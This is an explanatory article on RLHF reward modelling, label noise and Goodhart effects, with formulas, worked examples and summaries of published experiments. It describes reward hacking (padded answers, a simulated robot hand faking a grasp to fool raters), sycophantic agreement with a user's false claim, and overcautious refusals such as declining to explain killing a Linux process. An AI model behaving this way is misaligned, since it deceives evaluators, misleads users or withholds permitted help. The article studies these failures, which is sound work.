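# Noisy reward signals in RLHF and the failures attributed to them: reward hacking, overfitting, sycophancy, mode collapse and hedging

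## How RLHF learns a reward, and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards goals that people can recognize but cannot easily write down as a formula. People compare pairs of the system's outputs, a second model learns from their choices to predict which output people will prefer, and training then pushes the system towards outputs that the second model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which follows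 instructions. For mathematics and programming, developers can now replace the human judgement with an automatic check of the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, argues that RLHF remains necessary for subjective tasks, where no such check exists.

RLHF trains a language model using a prediction of what certain people chose on certain occasions, rather than a direct measure of what people want, and that prediction contains errors. Researchers have blamed these errors for several kinds of bad behaviour in language models, from flattery to excessive caveats, and often call them all "noise" even though they have little in common. Whether the blame is fair depends on the error, and each one enters at a different step of the procedure.

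### One prompt and two responses

Liu and colleagues use one example throughout their survey, taken from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on language-model responses. A user asks a model whether it knows who the South African president is. One response gives only a name, Jacob Zuma. The other says that as of its last update the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The person who compared them preferred the second, understandably, since Zuma left office in 2018.

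An RLHF run repeats this comparison many thousands of times, usually with both responses drawn from the model in training, called the policy. For each prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over possible responses. Ouyang and colleagues made their starting policy by training GPT-3 to imitate answers written by hired contractors. It also served as the reference policy, a fixed model that the policy should stay close to during later training. The team of about 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, so a single ranking contained up to 36 pairs.

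From these pairs the designers fit a reward model. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it produces a single number, the score, for a prompt and a response. The standard link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to every response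 to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, and a score of 2.3 has no meaning by itself.

The formula already allows for some human inconsistency, because it predicts that people choose almost at random between responses of nearly equal quality. It also predicts that their error rate approaches zero as the gap in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues considered this too optimistic because people make some errors at a constant rate, however obvious the right choice is. They therefore assumed that the human answers at random 10% of the time, which caps every predicted preference at 95%.

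### Training the policy on the score

In the final step the reward model's score becomes the proxy reward, the quantity that training maximizes in place of the true reward, meaning the quality that the designers want. The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y a response drawn from the policy, and π_ref the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. For each response that the policy produces, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy, then average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The weight β, or beta, sets the price of moving, so a small beta means strong optimization. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues warn, the policy may drift far from the reference policy and exploit weaknesses in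 the reward model.

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each response's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference policy says "Zuma" 60% of the time and "Ramaphosa" 40%, and the reward model scores "Ramaphosa" one point higher. With beta at 1, the share of "Ramaphosa" rises from 40% to 64%. With beta at 0.1, the same one-point lead multiplies its odds by e^10, about 22,000, and its share exceeds 99.99%. A one-point lead means that a response would be preferred in about 73 of 100 comparisons, but strong optimization turns that preference into near certainty, even when the reward model favors the wrong response.

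A language model has too many possible responses to compute Z(x), so developers approximate the solution. The classic method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranges the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, then fits those probabilities to the human comparisons without a separate reward model. Mistakes in the comparisons affect the policy under both methods.

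There is also a way to optimize without training the policy at all. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. This procedure also has a KL cost, for which researchers commonly use the formula

log N − (N − 1)/N

This comes to about 3.6 nats at N = 100 and about 5.9 at N = 1,000. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains the formula intuitively by comparing picking the best of N to drawing from the top 1/N of the distribution, which would give a divergence of log N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound, although earlier work had claimed it was exact. The bound is close to the true divergence when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the N draws. For a model with two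 equally likely outputs, it is far too high when N is large, because the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats.

Best-of-N suits light optimization because KL divergence from the original model grows only with the logarithm of N. On tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically train with reinforcement learning to around 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence. Researchers find it useful because they can calculate the strength of optimization from N, without a training run that could fail.

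### Three kinds of error

The simplest error is a slip, such as when an annotator means to choose Ramaphosa but clicks on Zuma, or gets tired and stops reading. Slips that flip labels independently of what the responses contain are random label noise, and more data overcomes them. Suppose everyone prefers the correct answer, but one label in five is flipped. Ramaphosa still wins four comparisons in five, and a reward model trained on enough of them will score Ramaphosa about 1.4 points higher, which is a smaller lead than it would learn without the noise but still the correct order.

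It is hard to tell how often annotators label carelessly. The contractors of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, but their disagreements include both careless mistakes and honest differences of taste. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that current techniques treat all disagreement between annotators as noise. When two groups of people want different things, giving each response a single score lets the majority prevail, and collecting more labels from the same mix of people does not change that.

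Systematic error, or bias, correlates with some feature of the response. If annotators tend to favour long answers, or answers that agree with them, their labels err in the same direction each time that feature appears. More data of the same kind reinforces the error in the reward model. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which people judged a simulated robotic hand from flat images. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Annotators could not distinguish this from a real grasp, so the labels would have been wrong even if every annotator had been attentive and honest.

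Random mistakes can be hard to tell apart from bias. Casper and colleagues give an example with two types of behaviour. Type A is always worth 1, and evaluators always recognize this. Evaluators give type B a 10 when they notice its merit, but 60% of the time they miss it and give a 0. Each oversight looks like ordinary inattention, but the oversights affect only type B, so B loses 60% of its comparisons and the reward model ranks it below A, although B's average value is four times as high. Collecting more comparisons, the remedy for random noise, would only confirm this ranking, even though it is natural to call such labels "noisy".

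The remaining kind of error, generalization error, can occur even when every label is correct. The reward model must extrapolate to responses for which it has little evidence, and it may extrapolate from the wrong feature. In the PRISM example, the preferred response had the right name, but it was also longer and more polite, and it included a caveat. That comparison alone fits a reward for correctness, one for length and one for hedging equally well. Other comparisons can narrow the choice, for instance if a long wrong answer loses to a short right one, but only for responses like those in the data. Casper and colleagues cite theoretical work in which many different reward functions fit the same feedback, even with unlimited data.

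Optimization makes the problem worse by changing which responses occur. The annotators judged responses from an early policy, but the trained policy produces others, some of which were rare or absent in the comparisons. Liu and colleagues stress that good predictions on the old responses don't guarantee good predictions on the new ones. Picking the highest-scoring responses also tends to select those whose reward is overestimated. More data helps if it covers the responses the policy currently produces. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the agent's current behaviour during training, and found that this prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This is done less thoroughly with language models. Ouyang and colleagues could repeat the cycle of labelling and training, but most of their comparisons still came from models that had only imitated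 demonstrations. Relabelling too often wastes labels, while relabelling too rarely lets the policy move towards responses for which the reward model is unreliable.

### The failures

Goodhart's law, in its popular form, covers most of what can go wrong: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart himself wrote that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, applies the law to the proxy reward and adds that it is still an open research question which errors in training produce which failures. The law doesn't specify how much pressure is too much, or whether slips and biases are equally dangerous.

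Reward hacking is the general case, in which the policy gains proxy reward through responses that are not correspondingly better in true reward. Asked who South Africa's president is, it might answer, "Cyril Ramaphosa. For context, South Africa has three capital cities, a rich history and a coastline on two oceans." If the reward model favours length, the padding raises the proxy reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) cites a stricter definition, under which optimizing the proxy must lower the true reward, so harmless padding would not count. The paper also classes sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, so the names of the failures overlap.

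A model overfits when what it learns from its training data fails to carry over to new data of the same kind. If the preferred responses in a small set of comparisons happened to begin with "Certainly", an overfitted reward model could score "Certainly! The president is Jacob Zuma." above the correct name alone. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset. Each response appeared in up to eight pairs, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem. In the same project, the models trained to imitate demonstrations overfitted after one pass by the usual statistical measure, yet further passes improved their ratings from people, so overfitting does not always mean worse behaviour.

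People often confuse overfitting with overoptimization, the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons will reveal overfitting, but it may not reveal overoptimization, because those comparisons contain the same sort of responses as the training data, while the optimized policy produces different ones. Detecting overoptimization requires measuring the true reward during training, and human judgement is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore uses a fixed reward model in place of human judges. The score from such a model is called the gold reward.

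Sycophancy means endorsing a user's mistaken claim or flawed work instead of correcting it. If the user says Zuma is surely still in office, a sycophantic policy replies, "Yes, you're right, Jacob Zuma is the president." Sycophancy differs from ignorance because the answer depends on the user's view. The same policy might have given the correct name to a user who expressed no opinion.

Mode collapse is a loss of variety beyond what quality requires. A model asked twenty times for the first line of a story might write "The rain had not stopped for three days" nearly every time, although the reference policy would have written twenty different openings. Some loss of variety is an improvement. Casper and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes, which does better to reply "probably" every time than to say "yes" in nine conversations and "no"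 in the tenth. Unlike the other failures, mode collapse may occur even when the reward has no errors, because the exponential factor in the solution above concentrates probability on high-scoring responses whether or not the scores are right.

Hedging means qualifying, apologizing or declining where a direct answer is warranted. The caveat in the PRISM response was reasonable, since a president can change after a model's training ends. A policy that hedges might add a caveat even to a fixed fact, such as the product of seven and eight, and write "Many would say 56, though I could be mistaken." Ouyang and colleagues listed long hedging answers to simple questions among the mistakes that InstructGPT still made. In the extreme form, the model refuses needlessly. Lambert recalls chat models of 2023 that declined to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer because harming processes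 is unethical. Users called this "too much RLHF", a diagnosis that he considers inaccurate. The balance between caution and helpfulness comes from the developers' guidelines for the data, and the instructions given to a deployed model also affect what it refuses.

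## What label noise does to a reward model

A reward model can learn to rank two responses correctly even when nearly a third of its training labels are wrong, as long as the errors are random. Published estimates of the error rate differ widely, and few show whether the errors are random.

### How noisy the labels are

The simplest measure of label noise is how often two people choose the same response. InstructGPT's contractors did so 72.6% of the time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 76% agreement for summaries, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers.

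Agreement between annotators can be converted into an error rate if we assume that every comparison has a right answer and that each annotator misses it independently with probability e. Two annotators then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², the chance that both are right or both are wrong. Agreement of 72.6% implies an error rate of about 16%, and 63% implies about 25%. These estimates count differences of taste as errors and leave out mistakes caused by shared biases, which show up as agreement.

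*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates noise with Cleanlab, a software library that compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags labels that look wrong. The paper's noise rate is the share of examples that Cleanlab flags.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Examples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
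| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | a language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These rates are rough. Pan and colleagues do not say which classifier they used or how they converted paired comparisons into single examples. The conversion matters for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, and for SHP, which pairs replies from Reddit. If the classifier saw one response at a time, a good response that lost to a better one would look mislabelled. The other three datasets avoid this problem because they used ratings on a scale. In any dataset, a flagged label may be a mistake, a close call or a minority opinion.

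Wang and colleagues instead trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, giving each the same comparisons in a different random order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the difference across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, which means that the models, on average, scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the annotator's label. In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of study advice. The average difference for that pair was −5.86.

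As a check, GPT-4 labeled a held-out set. It agreed with the human label on 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average lead, 54% of pairs with a lead near zero, and 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest. GPT-4 may share the reward models' biases, so its labels are weaker confirmation than labels from a second group of people would be. For HH-RLHF, then, estimates of label noise range from a quarter to two fifths, depending on the method.

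### Why random flips are tolerable

Return to the two answers about South Africa's president, and suppose that 80% of attentive annotators would prefer the one naming Ramaphosa. Now let chance flip a fraction e of the labels. A recorded vote for Ramaphosa is either a genuine vote that escaped flipping or a vote for Zuma that did not. If P is the true share and P′ the recorded share, then

P′ = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = (1 − 2e)P + e

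Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

P′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½)

Flipping each label with probability e multiplies a pair's distance from an even split by 1 − 2e. When e is below 0.5, this factor is positive, so most labels still favour the same response. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the preference reverses. A pair that splits annotators evenly stays at 50% at any flip rate, so random flips cannot create a preference.

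With P at 0.8 and e at 0.3, the recorded share is 0.62. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward lead is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which falls from 1.39 to 0.49. The two responses keep their order, but detecting it takes more comparisons. The margin over an even split is 0.4 times as large, and statistical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so closely matched pairs need roughly 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many. This pair needs about 9 times as many, because votes split 62 to 38 also vary more than votes split 80 to 20.

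Label noise shrinks large leads more than small ones. At a flip rate of 0.3, even a unanimous preference shows up as 70%, a lead of only 0.85. If A truly leads B by 1.39 and B leads C by the same amount, A leads C by 2.77. The noisy labels imply leads of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.74, and no set of scores fits all three, because the first two add up to 0.98 rather than 0.74. The fitted scores are a compromise, though still in the right order. Christiano and colleagues include this ceiling in their formula by allowing for random answers, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit ignores it.

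Smaller leads affect the policy in much the same way as a larger beta. With beta at 0.1, a lead of 1.39 multiplies a response's odds by about a million, while a lead of 0.49 multiplies them by about 130. The policy still moves in the right direction, but less far, and developers can compensate by lowering beta.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Shen and colleagues flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. They concluded that performance was unaffected until 30 to 40% of labels were flipped. But in their results, models trained with 30% of labels flipped kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. A model that scored 70% on the original labels and kept 78.9% of that would score about 55%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

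The lowest figure came from HH-RLHF, where the formula predicts the most harm. If a quarter of its labels were already wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random would leave 40% wrong, since some flips would correct existing errors. The models trained on UltraFeedback all kept at least 93% of their accuracy.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, using labels on a seven-step scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced a share of the labels with random draws from that scale. This is milder than flipping because a random draw often lands on the correct side. Replacing half the labels weakens the average signal about as much as flipping a quarter of them.

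RewardBench is a public test in which a reward model must score the better of two responses higher. Accuracy on it fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 80.4% with 25% of them replaced by random ones, 75.7% with 50%, and 72.2% with 75%. With every label random, accuracy was 53.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The drop at 25% may be partly chance, since the model trained with 25% random labels did as well on a second benchmark as the one trained on the original labels.

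The same study tested what it calls systematic noise, in which labels move one step along the scale. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6% even when every label moved. But each label was equally likely to move up or down, whatever the responses contained, and one step can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. The result shows that reward models tolerate imprecise labels, but it doesn't show whether they tolerate biased ones.

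### What accuracy hides

Accuracy measures how often the better response gets the higher score, but not by how much. Shen and colleagues also looked at the predicted probabilities, which moved closer to 50% as they flipped more labels, as expected from the derivation. So a reward model can keep most of its accuracy while losing much of its information about how strong preferences are.

Label noise can improve a reward model's measured calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if the responses it gives a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, the calibration error of a model trained on it fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The original model was probably overconfident, and the noise made its predictions less extreme. They point out that a model can reach zero error on this measure by always predicting the average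 label. Such a model would give every response a 50% chance of winning and be useless as a reward. The lower error is therefore weak evidence that the scores still reflect how strongly people prefer one response to another.

The size of a reward model's mistakes matters as well as their number. Afsharrad and colleagues compared a standard Bradley-Terry reward model with one trained to predict the seven-step labels. On RewardBench, the standard model ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the other ranked 282 wrongly. In those pairs, the standard model scored the wrong response higher by 3.83 on average, compared with 0.50 for the other model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3.83 means 98% confidence in the wrong response. Part of the difference may come from scale, because the second model's training also limits how widely its scores spread. Halving every score would halve these gaps without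 changing any ranking. Still, two models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how strongly they push a policy towards their mistakes.

Errors in the test labels also distort measured accuracy, following the same formula as flips in training. If a quarter of test labels are wrong at random, a perfect reward model scores 75% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 70%.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how a reward model handles rare kinds of response. Randomly flipped labels cancel out only when there are enough comparisons. Suppose everyone prefers the correct answer, chance flips 30% of labels, and only five comparisons bear on some unusual feature. Most of those five labels will be wrong about 16% of the time. With a hundred comparisons, this almost never happens. The resulting errors barely change average accuracy on a test set, where the feature is also rare, but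 they can matter a great deal if the policy starts producing it often. Collecting more labels of the usual kind is an inefficient remedy. Shen and colleagues found that reward models trained on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF could score higher on RewardBench than those trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

### Overfitting the labels

The derivation assumed that the reward model learns the average of many noisy votes, but a large network can also learn individual votes. If one annotator clicked on the Zuma answer by mistake, the network may learn that this particular answer won.

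Pan and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes this inevitable. If an example has a probability ρ of carrying a wrong label, its expected training loss is

(1 − ρ) · (loss against the right label) + ρ · (loss against the wrong label)

Minimizing the total therefore pushes the model to fit wrong labels too. With the usual loss, the prediction that minimizes this sum is the shrunken probability derived above, which still favours the right response when ρ is below one half. The formula alone therefore doesn't imply memorization, which also requires limited data and a model flexible enough to fit each example separately.

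The experiments suggest that reward models memorize noisy labels in part. The seven-step model of Afsharrad and colleagues predicted the exact label for 60% of its training pairs but only 30% of held-out pairs, a clear sign of overfitting. But when they randomized labels, accuracy fell on the training labels as well, whereas it would have stayed high if the model had memorized them freely. The predictions of Wang and colleagues' ten reward models also did not match a quarter of their training labels.

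Pan and colleagues trained a small network on top of fixed text representations for much longer, up to 600 passes through the data with early stopping. After they flipped 20% of the labels, predictions from standard training explained 64% of the variation in PKU-SafeRLHF's test ratings, compared with 77% for their noise-robust method. Some of that gap could come from predictions that span too narrow a range, which this measure also penalizes, rather than from memorized label errors.

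A reward model can also overfit without wrong labels. Wang and colleagues trained one only on the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences, where labels were most reliable. The training loss quickly approached zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. They attribute this to the pairs being so easy that the model could succeed with superficial patterns.

### Overfitting one reward model

Two reward models trained on identical labels can still score a response differently. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) compared ten such models on four RewardBench datasets. The variance of the ten scores for each preferred response averaged more than 4 on every dataset, a typical spread of about two points. This is substantial, since a two-point lead means an 88% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. The leads between preferred and rejected responses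 varied too, so the spread did not arise only because some models score everything higher.

The ten models share one language model, Gemma-2B, which Banerjee and Gopalan partly trained and then froze. They trained ten final layers on top, each turning the same internal representation into a score. Fitting a single layer of this kind has no local optima worse than the best one, so the disagreement probably comes from stopping before the layers converged, and from directions in which the data barely constrain the score. The ten also share the representation's mistakes, so models trained separately from the start might disagree more.

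This disagreement is random in origin, but it becomes a systematic error for the policy because developers usually train against one reward model throughout. If that model happens to overrate responses beginning with "Great question", it does so every time, and training on more prompts won't average out the error.

Banerjee and Gopalan looked for consequences in a small experiment. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, running PPO four times against each of the ten reward models, and scored the 40 resulting policies with a larger reward model. The average score rose from 0.19 for the original GPT-2 to 0.34. But the standard deviation across policies was about 0.24, larger than the average gain, so some policies may well have been worse than the original. PPO's randomness contributed to the spread. Continuations of at most ten tokens are also very different from a chat assistant's answers.

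Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested this more directly. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model (their name for a reward model) on each half, then trained policies against one model and scored them with both. The two scores were similar early in training. Later, the score from the model used in training rose above the held-out model's score, so part of the apparent improvement was specific to that model. Larger preference models were more robust.

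The gap between the two scores reveals errors that depend on which half of the data a preference model was trained on, but not errors common to both halves. If the annotators in both halves liked flattery, both preference models would reward it, and the scores would rise together while the policy got worse.

### Noise that depends on the example or the rater

Annotators err more on some comparisons than on others. For example, checking a date takes effort, while a rude tone is obvious. Suppose 90% of careful annotators would prefer the accurate answer to the inaccurate one, and 90% would prefer the polite answer to the rude one. If chance flips 40% of the accuracy labels and 5% of the tone labels, the recorded shares fall to 58% and 86%. Most labels still favour the accurate and polite answers, but the reward leads are now 0.32 for accuracy and 1.82 for politeness, although they should be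 equal. If the reward model adds these leads together, it will score a polite but inaccurate answer 1.5 points above a rude but accurate one. This systematic error arises because the flip rates differ, even though the flips themselves are random.

Pan and colleagues call this instance-dependent noise and consider it typical of preference data. But the error rates they report for their own experiments depend only on whether the original label was positive or negative, so those experiments provide little evidence about instance-dependent noise.

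Uneven noise is also hard to tell from honest disagreement after the fact. Wang and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF into ten groups by the average lead their ten models gave the chosen response over the rejected one, and trained a new reward model on each group. Models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Flipping the labels in the lowest groups improved the results. One would expect this if the labels were mistakes, but also if they came from a minority with consistent but different preferences, since the models learn mainly from the majority. In the second case, flipping the labels would erase a real opinion.

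The same person may also judge differently from one day to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that long exposure to distressing material shifts what annotators reward, for example towards responses that offer immediate, unconditional validation. If such states vary independently around a stable preference, they average out like random noise, but a persistent shift remains however many labels the developers collect. If a fraction f of labels comes from annotators in the altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing the validating response by δ, the recorded share of labels favouring that response rises by f · δ.

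With f at 20% and δ at 0.15, the validating response in an evenly matched pair wins 53% of the labels instead of 50%, which adds about 0.12 to its reward lead. With beta at 0.1, this small increase would raise that response's share from 50% to about 77% in a policy choosing between the two. Flipping 30% of the labels at random would have left the pair even.

Shared working conditions add a separate problem by making annotators' judgements correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group. These annotators provide only as much information as about 48 independent annotators. The correlation makes any estimate less certain without changing the average shift. It can also make the bias harder to notice, since annotators who drift together still agree with one another.

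These numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no measurements of their own, and most of the evidence they cite for strain among annotators comes from content moderation rather than ranking responses. They predict that, if the effect is real, preferences will drift within a work session and as exposure accumulates, even after accounting for changes in topic, model version and labelling instructions. Testing this requires knowing who made each judgement and what that person had already seen, and available preference datasets rarely record either reliably.

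## Why choosing high-reward answers also selects for error

Gao and colleagues asked a language model what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a small reward model to pick the best answer. From 10 answers it picked "A sponge", and from 100 it picked a description of a tornado. The small reward model scored the tornado above the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), but the gold reward model scored it below (−0.34 against 0.48). Drawing more answers raised the chance of finding a better one, but also the chance of finding one that the small model badly overrated. A single question proves little, and the small model's pick from 30,000 answers again scored well on the gold model. Still, any procedure that picks high scores will favour overrated responses to some extent. The harm depends on how often very large errors occur and whether some kinds of response attract larger errors than others.

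### Error that is independent of quality

The simplest model of a flawed reward is

proxy reward = true reward + error

where the error is independent of the true reward, so that knowing how good a response is tells you nothing about how badly the reward model misjudges it. If both parts follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues show that responses with a given proxy reward have an average true reward of

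average true reward + (proxy − average proxy) · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

Var is variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction at the end is the share of any gain in proxy reward that is real.

Suppose a system uses best-of-100 sampling, and the true reward and the error both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The proxy reward then has a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.4. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the chosen response's proxy reward is about 3.5. Half of that is error, which leaves a true reward of about 1.8. A perfect reward model would have picked a response with a true reward of about 2.5. To reach 2.5 with the noisy model, the system would have to draw about 3,000 responses instead of 100.

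The errors average zero across all 100 responses, but the winner's error averages 1.8, because overrated responses are more likely to win. The same thing happens in exams, where the top scorers usually do a little worse on the next test because luck contributed to their first result. This effect is called regressional Goodhart.

Training with a KL penalty gives a similar result. Since the proxy reward is a sum, the exponential factor in the optimal policy splits in two:

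exp(true reward / β) · exp(error / β)

If the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor has the same average among good responses as among bad ones, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. At any given beta, the policy therefore reaches the same true reward as it would without the error, but with a larger KL divergence from the reference policy. With both variances at 1 and beta at 0.5, the true reward rises to 2 either way, but the KL divergence is 4 nats with the error and 2 without it. The error therefore lowers the true reward if developers stop training at a fixed KL. At 4 nats, they get a true reward of 2, compared with 2.8 with a perfect reward model.

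Independent, normally distributed error makes optimization less effective, but it never makes the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only kind of error, the gold reward would always rise with the proxy reward. In their experiments the gold reward rose and then fell, so the errors of real reward models must have a different distribution, depend on the response, or both.

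### Heavy-tailed error

Under a normal distribution, very large errors are so rare that they hardly matter. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, as with financial market returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors.

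They prove in Theorem 1 that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, there is another distribution whose average is as high as you like and whose KL divergence from the original is as small as you like. Theorem 2 covers light-tailed distributions, where a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded change in the average, and the change approaches zero as the divergence does. Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, with a finite average, some policy earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and that the model writes by appending one token at a time, which describes RLHF well.

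None of these three theorems requires the error to be independent of the true reward. Together they imply that if the true reward is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, a policy can earn unlimited proxy reward while being no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

To see how this can happen, suppose that the probability of an error above t is 1/t² for every t above 1. An error above 10,000 then occurs once in 100 million responses, and such errors average 20,000. Now consider a policy that produces them once in 1,000 responses and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average proxy reward is higher by about 20. The KL cost is roughly

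0.001 · ln(0.001 / 0.00000001) ≈ 0.01 nats

The KL divergence is this small because its formula multiplies the logarithm of a huge ratio by a tiny probability. With standard normal error, raising the average by 20 would require a KL divergence of at least 20²/2, or 200 nats.

Rarer and larger errors raise the proxy reward even more for the same KL divergence. A policy that produces errors above one million once in 10,000 responses gains about 200 in proxy reward with a KL divergence of less than 0.002 nats. Nearly all its responses are still ordinary, so the true reward hardly changes.

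According to Theorem 4, the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as beta approaches zero if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, the true reward has no upper limit, and the proxy reward varies continuously. This follows from the cancellation described above. The theorem needs somewhat lighter tails than it states. If the error's tail falls exponentially, the average of exp(error / beta) becomes infinite once beta is small enough, and then no optimal policy exists.

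Theorems 1 and 3 show that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow during training, so the true reward could still improve. They are more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold KL at a fixed target. With KL fixed, a policy can make room for more extreme exploits by letting the quality of its ordinary responses slip back. A bounded reward would rule out the catastrophe, but it can create a new error where the true reward is heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

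Heavy-tailed error also causes problems when a system selects high scorers, as best-of-N does. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with independent error added. When the error had an exponential tail, stricter selection raised the average true value until it levelled off. When the error followed a power law (like the 1/t² tail above, but falling faster), stricter selection raised the average at first, then sharply lowered it to its level before any selection.

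The drop is easiest to understand at a very high threshold, such as a proxy reward of 100. The best possible response needs an error of at least 99 to pass, and the worst needs at least 100. Under the 1/t² tail, the worst response passes 98% as often as the best, so passing is almost no evidence of quality. Under normal error, an error of at least 99 is vastly more likely than one of at least 100, so selection still favours the better response.

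El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how strictly one can safely select when the error follows a power law and the true value is bounded. If the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can do harm. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1%, which is roughly what best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the true value also follows a power law, harm begins only with much stricter selection. If the true value's tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy becomes a better guide among the highest-scoring answers.

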